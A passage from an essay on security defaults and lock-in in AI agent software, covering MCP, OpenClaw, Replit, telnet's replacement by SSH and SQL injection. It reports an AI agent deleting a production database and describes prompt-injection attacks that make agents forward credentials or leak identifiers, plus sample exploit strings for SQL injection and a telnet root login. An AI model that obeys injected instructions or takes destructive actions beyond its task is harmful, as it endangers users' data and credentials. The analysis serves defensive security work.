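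Permissions can also widen when the user changes mode. Dai and colleagues found 123 projects in which the interactive version checks an action, but the agent might reach the same action by another route, such as an automatic mode or a setup script. They flagged these routes for review and did not confirm that each was a vulnerability. Most of the 123 projects had approval controls somewhere, but a control on one route doesn't necessarily cover the others.

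### Replit's database deletion

Replit is an online service for building and hosting software, often with the help of its agent. In July 2025 the agent deleted a production database, the live data behind a working application. Programmers normally develop against a separate copy so that mistakes don't affect users. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to an overly broad sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task.

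The agent had a sandbox, but the sandbox included the live database. Running an agent on a remote machine protects the files on the user's laptop, but not a database that the agent has permission to change. In Hardy's terms, the agent held an authority that its task didn't need, so an ordinary error could cause the damage without an attacker.

Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues also use the incident to illustrate permissions that build up over time, and list it as a consequence of default-open designs. These explanations call for different remedies. If permissions had built up, Replit would need a way to revoke them, but if the agent had write access from the start, as the account of the sandbox configuration suggests, Replit would need to change the agent's initial permissions.

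The second remedy is simpler and more reliable. An agent that starts with a test database and no credentials for the live one can't delete live data by mistake, however badly it misunderstands the task. An approval prompt before destructive commands would help too, but only if the user noticed which database the command would change.

### OpenClaw and the agent's own interface

Many agents accept requests over a network, through a web page or a programming interface. Anyone who can use that interface can use the agent's tools, so the safe default is to accept connections only from the user's own computer and to require a password or token. Dai and colleagues found that Cherry Studio, a desktop AI assistant, checks a token before it allows access to sensitive local functions. They also found that HexStrike AI let requests reach the host computer's shell without a login.

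OpenClaw brought this problem to wide attention in 2026. It is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, where it can execute shell commands and read and change files. VentureBeat reported that the security firm Bitsight had counted an increase from about 1,000 to more than 30,000 instances exposed to the public internet within two weeks. Another firm, Token Security, found that employees at 22% of its corporate customers were running OpenClaw without IT approval.

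An exposed instance may still require a password. The count also doesn't show whether OpenClaw's default settings or the owners exposed these instances. But even a small share without a working login would be serious, because a stranger who got in would control an agent that can run shell commands.

Researchers disagree about how much OpenClaw restricts its agent by default. Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, write that its architecture lacks built-in security constraints, although they also mention permission policies that can block some operations. Wang and colleagues say that OpenClaw denies access by default at the agent level and allows tools inside the sandbox. They cite Shan and colleagues' paper for OpenClaw, so the citation doesn't settle the disagreement.

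Shan and colleagues tested OpenClaw with six models on 47 attack scenarios. Without extra protection, it withstood 17% to 83% of them, depending on the model. They then added a layer that combined a list of safe operations, 35 detection rules, a model that judged the intent of each instruction, and human approval for risky actions. This raised the range to 19% to 92%. Changing the model made far more difference than adding the layer, so a user who switches to a cheaper model may lose most of their protection without changing any security settings.

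OpenClaw did worst against sandbox escapes, withstanding only 17% of attacks on average. However, in the tests without the extra layer, the "sandbox" was a folder, and the researchers logged commands that reached outside it but didn't block them. The figure therefore mostly measures how often the models refused to leave the folder, not how well OpenClaw would withstand attacks inside a boundary that the operating system enforces.

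### Stored credentials

An agent often holds passwords, login tokens or the keys it needs to call a model. A tool that runs as a separate program may inherit them, as some MCP tools do. They can also end up in a log or in the text sent to the model. A safer default gives each tool only the credentials it needs and removes secrets from everything else.

Dai and colleagues found that 155 of the 157 projects they studied had credentials that a tool or another program might reach. Of these, 99 had some way to manage or hide secrets. Gemini CLI, for example, can remove sensitive values from its logs and from the environment it passes to tools. Browser Use, a framework for agents that control a web browser, has tests to check that it removes password fields from its copy of a page before sending that copy to the model.

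Hiding credentials from the model doesn't stop the agent from misusing its access. VentureBeat describes an attack in which OpenClaw summarises an email that contains a hidden instruction and then forwards credentials to an outside address. The agent uses a permitted service and its own valid login, so the company's security software detects nothing unusual. A login token that allowed the agent to read email but not send it would block that route, regardless of the model's output.

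Dai and colleagues found security tests in 95 of the 157 projects, usually for a specific boundary such as a blocked website or a protected file. Only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks, even though most of the projects had approval controls that an attacker would try to bypass this way.

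## What keeps the standard loop and its tool protocol in place

Anthropic could make auto mode the default in Claude Code with a single release because it controls the product. Nobody has such control over the agent loop, or over the formats and connectors that competing products share. Several things might hold these shared parts in place: message formats, libraries of connectors, the way companies train models, copied example code and promises of compatibility. The evidence is much better for some of these than for others, and is best for MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools.

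### Formats and connectors

A harness describes its tools to the model in a set format and has to recognise a tool call in the model's reply. Model providers use different formats, so a harness written for one provider needs changes before it works with another. This is an example of David's technical interrelatedness, but translating a tool description from one format to another takes little code, and LangChain has offered a common interface to different models since its first release. A plan-first design like ReWOO could use the same tool-call formats.

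Connectors are a larger investment. If ten agent products each need to reach 50 services, such as a calendar or a database, developers have to write 10 × 50 = 500 connectors without a shared protocol. With one, they write a client for each product and a server for each service, for a total of 60 pieces of software. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* gave this problem as the reason for MCP, noting that every new data source had needed its own custom integration.

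The same arithmetic makes MCP hard to replace. An eleventh product can reach all 50 services by adding one MCP client, while a product that supports only a new protocol can reach none until somebody writes servers for that protocol.

LangChain's own connectors gave developers a reason to stay with it. An MCP server works with any framework that includes an MCP client, so MCP has made individual frameworks easier to leave while giving everyone more reason to keep MCP.

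Unlike trains, which usually fit only one track gauge, agents can support two protocols at once. A rival to MCP could therefore spread gradually, without anyone having to give up their existing connections. But maintaining both takes extra work, and few developers will do it unless the new protocol offers something MCP can't.

### Training inside harnesses

Gertler and colleagues note that companies post-train models with particular harnesses. Post-training comes after a model has learned to predict text, and much of it consists of practice on tasks. If those tasks run inside one harness, the model learns that harness's editing commands, error messages and cycle of one action followed by one result. A developer who builds a different kind of harness then has a model with no practice in it, so the new design may score worse for that reason alone. Its first users would then have to accept a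 lower payoff, like the first users of technology B in Arthur's second table.

Typists' training was also the hardest part of the QWERTY system to change. But an office had to retrain each typist separately, whereas a company can retrain a model once and supply it to every customer. So a handful of companies could end this form of lock-in for everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI make both models and harnesses, so they would get some of the benefit themselves.

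There is little direct evidence for this kind of lock-in. Gertler and colleagues mention the training only in passing and don't measure its effect. They also cite a case where a better harness raised GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench from 2.7% to 28.3% without retraining. Liu and Han found that swapping one coding harness for another usually changed no more results than rerunning the same one.

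Models therefore seem to move fairly easily between versions of the open loop. Moving to a design that fixes the plan before reading any outside text could be harder. To find out, a company would have to train a model for that design and compare it with one trained for the same amount on the loop.

### Copied code and compatibility promises

Coding models learn from public code, where old examples outnumber new ones for some time after any change. When a model repeats an old pattern, it adds another example for later developers and models to learn from. This plausibly contributes to lock-in, but there is little evidence of how much. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* announces a product feature that detects one unsafe MCP pattern in AI-generated code, which suggests that the firm expects models to write it, but gives no figure for how often they do. Coding agents may also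 avoid old patterns by looking up the current documentation before they write code.

Example code can become a default because people start from it. Anthropic launched MCP with ready-made servers for what it called popular enterprise systems, including Google Drive, Slack and Postgres. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the repository of these servers describes them as educational examples that are not ready for production, and offers no bounties for vulnerabilities found in them. A developer who followed the launch announcement could easily have installed a server without seeing that notice.

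When LangChain moved its older chains and agents to `langchain-classic` in version 1.0, existing users could keep their applications running by installing the extra package and changing the lines that import the old code. The maintainers still carry code that they advise people not to use, but new users get the new agent by default. Providing compatibility through a separate package made it easier to change that default, because the maintainers didn't have to break every old application.

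The drawback is that users can keep an old design for as long as they like. LangChain's promise of no breaking changes before version 2.0 may be more restrictive. Making agents pause for approval by default would break applications that run unattended, so the maintainers would probably have to wait for the next major version or leave approval optional.

### MCP from desktop add-on to industry standard

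On 25 November 2024, Anthropic released MCP, which David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers had created there. Willison (2024) explained that day in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that the first working version was part of the Claude desktop app. Users could set up the app to run extra programs, called servers, on their own computers. The app exchanges messages with each server over standard input and output (stdio), the basic text channels that an operating system gives every program. Each server lists its tools, which the model can then call. Anthropic said that toolkits for running remote servers in production would follow.

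The first specification also supported connections over the web, but only the second added a full authorisation framework. According to the March 2025 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025), this framework builds on OAuth 2.1, a version of the standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The June revision added a defence against malicious servers that try to obtain login tokens, and a page of security advice (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

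| Version | Changes relevant to security or lock-in |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Local servers over stdio and an early web connection |
| March 2025 | Authorisation framework; new web connection; labels for tools that only read data or can destroy it; sending messages in batches |
| June 2025 | Protection for login tokens; security advice; no more batches |
| November 2025 | Experimental support for long-running tasks |
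| July 2026 | No sessions or opening handshake; stricter authorisation; formal deprecation policy |

Adding authorisation late was easy partly because it was optional. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules before the July 2026 revision, local servers were not supposed to use the authorisation framework. They were to take their credentials from the environment, the settings a program inherits when it starts. Existing servers could carry on as before, and anyone could still run a remote server without a login.

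MCP spread quickly. *One Year of MCP* (Model Context Protocol, 2025), published on the protocol's first anniversary, described it as a little open-source experiment that had become the de facto standard in under twelve months. In December 2025 the project reported 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of its SDKs, the code libraries for building clients and servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). By July 2026 monthly downloads had passed 400 million, a fourfold increase within the year, according to *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026). *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, by lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), put the figure close to half a billion.

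These figures include repeated downloads of the same package by automated build systems, so they don't show how many people use it. The list of companies that support MCP is better evidence of how established it is. By the end of 2025, users could connect MCP servers to Claude and also to ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, whose makers all compete with Anthropic.

In the same December announcement, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, Block and OpenAI set up as a fund within the Linux Foundation. The new foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, while MCP's existing maintainers keep control of its technical direction. This probably strengthens MCP's position, because competitors have less reason to fear that Anthropic will control the standard, and so less reason to build a rival. There is also now a recognised group that can organise a change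 for everyone, which the typewriter industry never had.

### The dispute over local launch

In April 2026 OX Security reported that MCP's official SDKs run whatever command the settings for a local server contain. The feature has to work this way in some form, because starting a local server means running a command. If the command starts an unrelated program, the client reports an error, but the program has already run. This becomes dangerous when a product lets someone other than the user influence the settings, for example through a web form, a prompt injection or a listing in a public directory of servers.

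The firm estimated the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Neither the download count nor the upper limit of 200,000 measures how many systems an attacker could have taken over. To exploit a server this way, an outsider has to be able to both reach the machine and change the command.

OX Security's tests are more convincing than its estimates. Its researchers ran commands on six live production platforms, and nine of the eleven MCP directories they tried accepted a malicious test entry. The researchers list ten affected products, most of them rated critical, and mark only three as patched. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* reports over ten patched vulnerabilities, which is hard to reconcile with that list.

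According to OX Security, Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol. It considered the launch method a secure default and held developers responsible for checking any input that reaches it. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes similar replies from other companies. LangChain said that an application's author must validate untrusted input, and Cursor said that a user has to accept any edit to the settings file. Google, by contrast, called the behaviour in Gemini CLI a known issue that it had no plans to fix soon.

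Anthropic has a good case for its position. A client can't find out whether a program supports MCP without starting it. Penligent, a security vendor, argues on its blog that the bug is in products that let an outsider submit the command instead of offering a fixed template that developers have reviewed. An SDK receives the command as text that doesn't show whether the user or an attacker wrote it, but the application often has that information. GitHub's own installation was an exception in OX Security's tests, so products can include this protection.

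According to Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, the security company ARMO made a related argument. ARMO compared starting a local server to running `git clone` or `npm install`, which programmers use every day to fetch other people's code, and advised teams to treat MCP servers like any other outside package.

OX Security also proposes adding a list of permitted commands to the official SDKs, but this would give limited protection. Many MCP servers start through general-purpose launchers that can download and run almost any package, so permitting the launcher permits nearly everything. One of the ten products OX Security listed already restricted commands in this way, and the researchers bypassed the restriction.

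Anthropic's argument is less persuasive as a defence of the default. Patch Day Alert called ARMO's comparison "technically substantive and practically irrelevant", because so many separate teams had built the same flaw into their products. Developers are responsible for their own applications, but when many make the same mistake with the same library, changing the library will usually prevent more harm than issuing another warning.

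According to SecurityWeek, OX Security also proposed an explicit "dangerous mode" that a developer would have to turn on. This is its most practical suggestion, and LangChain had already done the same with `allow_dangerous_code`. An opt-in wouldn't stop a careless developer, as Langflow's hardcoded setting showed, but it would warn people who had never read a security policy.

### What has changed since

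After OX Security's initial report, Anthropic updated its security guidance to recommend using such MCP adapters "with caution". The project-wide version of Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* now explains that the SDK doesn't try to protect the client from a malicious local server because such a server can already run any code once the user has started it. The policy states, "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox." Anyone who wants to run local servers with fewer privileges has to enforce that isolation themselves.

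A separate proposal on the Model Context Protocol site would require clients that install a local server with one click to show the complete command, with a warning, and get consent before running it. Visual Studio Code and Cursor already show a consent dialogue. A dialogue should help people at their own computers if they read it, but it doesn't protect a web service where the attacker fills in the form.

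The large July 2026 revision did not change how clients launch local servers. *The MCP 2026-07-28 Release Candidate* (Vaughan, 2026) told users of OpenAI's Codex that how they operate local servers would not change. In August, *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) proposed that local servers use the same web-style messages as remote ones. Local servers would still send these messages over stdio, so the client would presumably still start the server program.

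The revision made major changes to remote connections. Previously, a client opened a session with a remote server and had to keep using the copy of the server that issued it. Now every request contains all the information needed to answer it, so any copy can respond. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) acknowledged that this would break existing software and gave SDK maintainers ten weeks to prepare. All four main SDKs supported the new version by the end of the first day, according to *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026).

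That speed is good evidence against the strongest claims of lock-in. The maintainers replaced a central part of the protocol despite hundreds of millions of monthly downloads. But they were moving people from one version of MCP to another on a shared schedule, and the new version made remote servers easier to run. North American railways settled on a common track width under similar conditions. Persuading people to adopt a security restriction is harder, because those who have to do the work often see no immediate improvement.

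SDK support also comes well before general use. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) advised developers that the June 2025 version was still more widely implemented than the November version.

The maintainers don't want breaking changes to become normal. Their new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. For example, they deprecated an older way of registering clients in July, but it still works. They were less cautious in MCP's first year, when they added message batches in March 2025 and removed them in June. The policy gives developers a more stable base to build on, but it may also keep an unsafe feature available for longer.

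Kale, who has built agent systems with MCP for two years, argues that the revision moves security work from the protocol to developers. The new way of keeping track of a task could do this. A server that needs to remember something, such as a shopping basket, can give the model an identifier to pass back in later calls. The maintainers like this because the model can see the identifier and use it with other tools. But the identifier then sits in the same context as text from web pages and emails. An instruction injected through that text could make the agent send the identifier to an attacker, who could use it if the server accepts it as sufficient proof of access. Developers can prevent this by also checking who is making the request, but the protocol doesn't do that for them.

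### The case that the loop won on merit

MCP's history doesn't show that the open loop is locked in. MCP only carries the tool calls, so a program that planned every step in advance could use the same servers. The loop may simply be the best general design, and there are strong arguments that it is.

The loop needs no special engineering for each website or task. Hand-written procedures such as STeP's can do better on known tasks, but a company that wants one product to handle millions of different requests can't write a procedure for each one in advance.

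Frameworks have also changed their agent interfaces repeatedly. LangChain alone went through several in its first three years, and developers had to learn a new one each time. Only the loop survived all of these changes, although developers had written code for the earlier interfaces too. This suggests that old code is not enough to keep a design in place.

Rewriting software also takes less work with AI. Gertler and colleagues describe a team at OpenAI that built a product of about a million lines without writing any of the code by hand. They add that leading coding agents now generate parts of their own harnesses. A company that wanted a different design could have agents port its harness and run the tests, which would once have taken a team of programmers months.

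Finally, somebody could profit from replacing the loop. A coding agent as capable as Claude Code but much harder to hijack would appeal to banks and hospitals, and its maker could recover the development costs from customers, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect. On this view, if no company has replaced the loop despite having the money, models and motive to do so, the most likely reason is that the alternatives aren't good enough.

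These arguments explain convincingly why the loop won, and they make it very unlikely that old library code is holding anyone back. They are weaker evidence that the loop is the best choice once security counts. Customers can easily see whether an agent finishes a task, but they have much more trouble judging how it would respond to an attack. Most popular benchmarks don't measure this either, so a company that gave up some flexibility for security would struggle to prove that its product was better.

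AI-generated code solves only part of the migration problem. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that developers who implement MCP spend most of their integration time on authorisation. An agent can write much of that code, but the organisation that owns the data still has to decide who may see it, test the new connection and put it into service. AI-generated code also helps the existing standard, because every server that a model builds makes MCP more useful. Anthropic advertised in 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was good at building MCP servers quickly.

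### Which layers are hard to change

MCP clearly meets two of David's three conditions. Its clients and servers have to match, and each new server makes every client more useful. It only partly meets the third, investment that people can't easily reverse, because the code in a connector is easy to replace but the approvals and login arrangements around it are not. The result of the four-question test differs for each part of an agent.

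| Part | Known alternative | Cost of switching alone | Cost if everyone switches | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A framework such as LangChain | Other frameworks, or a short loop of one's own | Low to moderate | Not needed | Each developer |
| A provider's tool-call format | Other providers' formats | Low with a translation layer | Moderate | Model providers and framework maintainers |
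| MCP as a whole | Custom connectors or a new protocol | High, because the product loses access to existing servers | Moderate for code, high for approvals and testing | Maintainers, client makers and thousands of server operators |
| MCP's rule that any configured command runs | An opt-in setting | Low for one product | Moderate | SDK maintainers, then developers |
| Training for the open loop | Training for a plan-first design | Very high for anyone who can't train a model | High, but only a few companies pay | Model makers |

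Developers don't seem locked in to individual libraries. They can leave LangChain without asking anyone else to move, and many already have. Tool-call formats are harder to change because every provider and harness depends on one, but software can translate between formats, so relying on any particular one causes few problems. The general practice of having models produce structured tool calls would be difficult to remove, but there is little reason to do so, since safer designs can use it too.

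MCP is the clearest case of lock-in, at least against a rival protocol. Client makers would have to support a new standard before it had many servers, and server operators would have to support it before it had many clients. MCP's own maintainers can change it much more easily, and they replaced its session system in one release. They could therefore fix most of what is wrong with its defaults. The rule about local commands has survived because they think it is correct, and that can keep it in place as long as lock-in would.

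Training is the hardest factor to judge. Most developers have to accept the design their model was trained on, however easy it is to write code for another. The few companies that train leading models could train them for a different design without anyone else's agreement, and they already train new models regularly. But each company would have to pay for the extra training now, and would earn the money back only if customers chose an agent for its resistance to attack.

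## Telnet and the slow move to SSH

Telnet's history shows how long a shared default can last after people learn that it is unsafe. MCP is only two years old, so its history is too short to show this. Telnet is a protocol for using one computer from another. It sends what the user types, including passwords, and the output that comes back as readable text. SSH (Secure Shell) does the same job with encryption and has been available to download since July 1995. In January 2026, an outside scan still found almost 800,000 internet addresses that looked like telnet servers.

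### What telnet took for granted

*Network Subsystem for Time Sharing Hosts* (Carr, 1969) proposed telnet when the Arpanet, the American research network that preceded the internet, was just starting up. In the paper's example, a user at the University of Utah wants to run a program on a computer at the Stanford Research Institute. The user starts telnet on the Utah machine and names the other site, and the Utah machine then passes every character along unaltered. The Stanford computer prompts for a login in the usual way. Telnet has no way to distinguish a password from other typing, so it sends the password unaltered too.

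Carr wrote that the program "does very little" and should fit in a single page of memory. He called it a "level 0" program that would "quickly be surpassed".

The connection required Stanford to be willing to accept another outside user and Utah to have cleared its own user for network access. Carr didn't discuss eavesdropping, which was reasonable in 1969. He named four sites, all of them research institutions that expected to let in each other's users. Bortzmeyer (2026) points out in *RFC 15 : Network Subsystem for Time Sharing Hosts* that remote login was almost the only use anyone planned for the network. The user in Carr's example had dialled in to the Utah computer by telephone, so the typing crossed an unencrypted line before it reached the Arpanet.

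*Telnet Protocol Specification* (Postel and Reynolds, 1983) set the lasting standard in May 1983. It gave telnet port 23, the numbered channel on which a server listens for telnet connections. Postel and Reynolds were mainly concerned that terminals differed, so they defined an imaginary one, the network virtual terminal. Each computer had to translate only between its own equipment and the virtual terminal, which saved work in much the same way as MCP does for connectors.

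The Telnet specification covers carriage returns and the bell in detail but doesn't mention passwords, encryption or attackers. It lets the two computers negotiate extra features, and somebody could have added encryption as one of them. But either side may refuse any feature, and both must support the plain version, so after a refusal the password would still have been sent as readable text.

By then other software depended on telnet too. The protocols for file transfer (FTP) and email (SMTP) both incorporate parts of it, according to an internet standards document reproduced in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia.

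### The password thefts of 1994

On 3 February 1994, CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to security incidents, published *Ongoing Network Monitoring Attacks*. Intruders were breaking into Unix computers through known flaws and installing sniffers, programs that record network traffic. On many local networks of the time, every message reached every machine, and the sniffer switched off the filter that normally made a machine ignore messages addressed to others.

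It then saved up to the first 128 keystrokes of each new telnet, FTP or rlogin session (rlogin was another remote login program), which was enough to capture the account name and password because people type those first. CERT/CC reported that the intruders had already captured access information for tens of thousands of systems. According to a review of the year's advisories on the USENIX site, the known scale had grown from a few isolated reports within a week, and the incident received extensive media attention. So administrators had clear public notice by February 1994, nearly 25 years after Carr's proposal.

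CERT concluded that the only effective long-term solution was to stop sending reusable passwords in readable form. It suggested one-time passwords, which are useless to an eavesdropper because each works only once. Sites could get one such system, S/KEY, for free, or buy handheld devices that calculated each password. But one-time passwords added a step to every login and left the rest of the session readable. An attacker could also wait until the user had logged in and then take over the connection.

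### A replacement written in three months

Early in 1995, someone planted a sniffer on the backbone of Helsinki University of Technology's network. An article reposted by TNN Support recounts that it collected thousands of names and passwords, some belonging to employees of a company run by Tatu Ylönen, a database researcher at the university. Ylönen told WebHosting.info in *I didn’t think this is a safe world* (2016) that he had known nothing about cryptography at the time. He read up on it and published the first version of SSH three months later.

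Ylönen (1996), *SSH*, describes a design in which the server sends the client a public key that identifies the machine and a second public key that changes every hour. The client generates a random session key, encrypts it with both public keys and sends it back. Only the real server can decrypt the session key, so an encrypted confirmation proves the server's identity. Both sides encrypt everything from then on, so the user can type an ordinary password and an eavesdropper sees only scrambled data.

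This works only if the client knows which public key belongs to the server, and in 1996 there was no directory to look it up in. SSH therefore normally accepted an unfamiliar server's key on the first connection and remembered it for later ones. An attacker who intercepted that first connection could pose as the server. Ylönen accepted this risk because it made SSH usable in most places, and cautious sites could configure it to refuse unknown servers.

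### Why administrators could switch alone

Switching from telnet to SSH was easy for users, who didn't have to relearn a skill as a QWERTY typist moving to Dvorak does. They typed `ssh` instead of `telnet` before the name of a machine and got the same command line. Connecting took about a second on a local network. Over long distances SSH could be faster than telnet because it compressed the data, and it also removed some of the fiddly setup for running graphical programs remotely.

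Each administrator could also move to SSH without waiting for others. Ylönen recalls in *The Story of Getting SSH Port 22* that he asked for port 22, which was free and lay between FTP's 21 and telnet's 23. Because SSH had its own port, an administrator could run it alongside telnet on one computer, move users over gradually, and then switch telnet off. Both ends of a connection needed the new software, but a university department or company often controlled both. Users could also install SSH without administrator rights, though with fewer functions.

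SSH also eased the transition by working with machines that didn't have it. According to Ylönen's README file of December 1995, a copy of which still comes with OpenSSH, the program displayed a warning and then connected through rsh, an older and insecure program. By the principle of fail-safe defaults, it should have refused to connect, just as it should have refused unknown keys. But both choices probably helped SSH spread, because an early adopter could use one command for every machine, including those whose administrators had done nothing to support it. The drawback was that old services could remain in use. Ylönen warned that security wouldn't improve at all unless administrators completely disabled rlogin and rsh.

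SSH was free as well. Ylönen's *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1995) offered the program and its source code to anyone, but warned American sites that they could break arms-export law by letting foreigners download it from them. According to the chapter *History of SSH* in an O'Reilly handbook, SSH had about 20,000 users in 50 countries by the end of that year, and Ylönen was getting 150 emails a day asking for support. The user count can only be a rough estimate, since Ylönen wrote in June 1996 that thousands or tens of thousands of sites were using SSH and that nobody knew how many people were.

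He soon founded a company, and later versions of SSH came with increasingly restrictive licences. The earlier code remained available, however, and in 1999 developers started OpenSSH from release 1.2.12, which the OpenSSH project history describes as the last one free enough to reuse. They wanted every operating system to ship with SSH, so that administrators would get it without choosing it. Sun added SSH to Solaris 9 in 2002, according to a timeline from OpenBSD.

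SSH's second version spread the same way. It was incompatible with the first, which had cryptographic weaknesses, but a server could support both. Provos and Honeyman (2001), in *ScanSSH*, sampled over two million random internet addresses a month. Between July 2000 and June 2001, the share of SSH servers that supported version 2 rose from about 15% to almost 50%. Nearly all the increase came from servers that still accepted version 1. The share that accepted only version 2 rose from 7% to 10%.

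### Counting the telnet servers that remain

No scan from the 1990s shows how fast administrators left telnet, but later scans show how much telnet remained. The security firm Rapid7 scanned the whole internet in spring 2016, as reported in Softpedia's *SSH adoption is gaining ground over Telnet*, and again for its *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020). The newest count is from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security organisation, as reported in TechRadar's *Experts flag around 800,000 Telnet servers exposed to remote attacks* (2026).

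| Date of scan | What the scan counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2016 | Open telnet ports | 14.8 million |
| Second quarter of 2020 | Systems offering telnet | 2,829,555 |
| January 2026 | Addresses with a telnet fingerprint | Almost 800,000 |

Telnet has clearly declined, but the speed is uncertain because the three scans counted slightly different things. A port can be open without a working telnet server behind it, so the 2016 figure may be too high. Taken at face value, the last two rows imply a fall of about 20% a year, but Rapid7 (2020) found only 7% fewer systems than it had in 2019. Scans also miss telnet inside homes and offices. If an internet provider blocks port 23, the count falls even though its customers' devices still run telnet.

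SSH had overtaken telnet long before the latest scan. In 2020 Rapid7 found about 17 million SSH services, six times the number of telnet systems, and 92% of the SSH services ran OpenSSH.

It is harder to establish what the remaining telnet devices are. In 2020 Rapid7 could match only 13.7% of them to a known type of software. TechRadar lists older Linux systems, routers and internet-connected appliances. Xcitium's *Critical Telnet Flaw Exposes 800,000+ Servers to Remote Root Access* (2026) describes the devices as mainly old embedded devices (equipment with a built-in computer) that rarely receive updates. It places about 380,000 in Asia, 170,000 in South America and 100,000 in Europe. Xcitium sells security products, but its description matches what Softpedia reported ten years earlier.

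### The GNU telnet flaw of January 2026

On 21 January 2026, a flaw in the telnet server of GNU Inetutils, a free collection of network programs, became public as CVE-2026-24061. The flaw let anyone who could connect to the server log in without a password as root, the account with full control of the machine.

A telnet client can send the server some settings, including a user name. The GNU server put this name into the command that starts the separate login program. That program has an option, `-f`, which skips the password check for users who have already been authenticated. If an attacker gave `-f root` as the user name, the login program read it as an option and opened a root session. As in SQL injection, data became part of a command, and encrypting the connection would not have prevented this.

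Censys' *January 27 Advisory* (2026) dates the flaw to a May 2015 release, so it went unnoticed for more than ten years. Attackers started trying to exploit it within hours of the announcement, and by 26 January the monitoring firm GreyNoise had seen attempts from 183 addresses.

The 800,000 addresses Shadowserver counted run telnet servers of every kind, and most don't use GNU's, so Xcitium's headline was misleading. Censys found 3,130 exposed machines whose greeting matched its search for the affected software, about 0.4% of Shadowserver's total. The search could have missed servers with an unusual greeting or included some that were already safe, but the number at risk was probably in the thousands. Few people still choose to run a general-purpose telnet server on the open internet, and most of the other addresses appear to belong to equipment that came with telnet built in.

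### Machines that nobody looks after

Computers that an administrator looks after can change quickly once someone tells the administrator about a problem. In February 2001, while Provos and Honeyman were testing their scanner, researchers disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over many SSH servers. About 90% of the 2,300 or so machines running SSH at the University of Michigan had known security problems. Provos and Honeyman sent lists of them to the administrators of each network, and within two months the share was below 20%. They considered this slow. Installing an update is easier than replacing a protocol, but each of those machines also had an administrator who could act on the list.

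A home router usually has no such person. Its owner may never have heard of telnet and has no reason to look for it, because the router works normally whether telnet is on or off. The manufacturer, which chose the default, has already been paid and gains little from changing it on old models. Much of the harm can also fall on strangers, as it did in 2016 when the Mirai malware spread through telnet and used infected devices to attack other people's websites.

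Limited hardware is a weaker excuse for keeping Telnet. Rapid7's 2020 scan found 1.25 million services running Dropbear, an SSH server small enough for routers and similar equipment. Manufacturers could therefore ship a secure default, but only in new products or through an update.

The 2026 flaw was easier to fix on ordinary computers than on devices such as routers and cameras. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, issued corrected packages for its supported releases, and an administrator could install one in minutes or remove telnet. For a router or camera with the same software, the manufacturer would have to build an update, and the owner would have to find out that it existed.

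## SQL string concatenation and the parameterised query

SQL injection, in which text typed into a website becomes part of a database command, has been as hard to eliminate as telnet. Many of the remaining telnet servers run on devices that nobody maintains, but SQL injection persists in code that programmers work on every day. It came from the usual way of writing a database query, which beginners learned from tutorials and each other, rather than from a setting that a vendor shipped.

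### A login query written two ways

SQL is the language that programs use to give commands to most databases. Suppose a website checks a login by joining the visitor's input to a fixed command. (A real site should store scrambled passwords, but that doesn't affect the example.)

```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name +
        "' AND password = '" + password + "'"
database.run(query)
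```

If Ana types `ana` and `secret`, the database receives this:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'ana' AND password = 'secret'
```

The quotation marks tell the database where each value begins and ends, but a visitor can type a quotation mark too. Someone who enters `ana' -- ` as the name and leaves the password blank produces a different command:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'ana' -- ' AND password = ''
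```

The typed quotation mark ends the name early, and the two dashes turn the rest of the line into a comment. The database therefore returns Ana's account without checking the password.

A parameterised query has placeholders where the values will go:

```
statement = database.prepare(
    "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ? AND password = ?")
statement.run(name, password)
```

The database works out the structure of the command while the placeholders are still empty. The program then sends the values separately, so they cannot change that structure. Given the same malicious input, the database looks for a user whose name is literally `ana' -- ` and finds nobody. This protection doesn't depend on a filter recognising the attack, and prompt injection has no equally complete fix.

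However, a placeholder can stand only for a value, not for the name of a table or column. If users can choose which column to sort by, the program still has to put the column's name into the command, so it should first check the name against a fixed list. FacturaScripts, an open-source accounting program, had a critical injection flaw in this part of a query, according to a February 2026 record in GCVE's vulnerability database.

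### What programmers could know in 1998

The first widely known public description of SQL injection appeared in the hacker magazine Phrack on 25 December 1998. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) explained that Microsoft SQL Server 6.5 accepted several commands in one message, so an attacker could add a whole new command to the one a web page was already sending. A colleague of rain.forest.puppy had reported this to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem.

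The article presents a query built by joining strings as typical code for ASP, Microsoft's system for building web pages. The attacker doesn't need a database password because the page has already logged in. In the sample code, the page logs in as `sa`, SQL Server's administrator account, so an injected command could do far more than a phone-book lookup required. The web page is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example.

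In the same article, rain.forest.puppy also suggested that developers double every quotation mark and check that numbers contain only digits. He then gave a good remedy, saying it was best to keep raw SQL out of web applications and have them call procedures stored on the database server, with the visitor's input passed as parameters.

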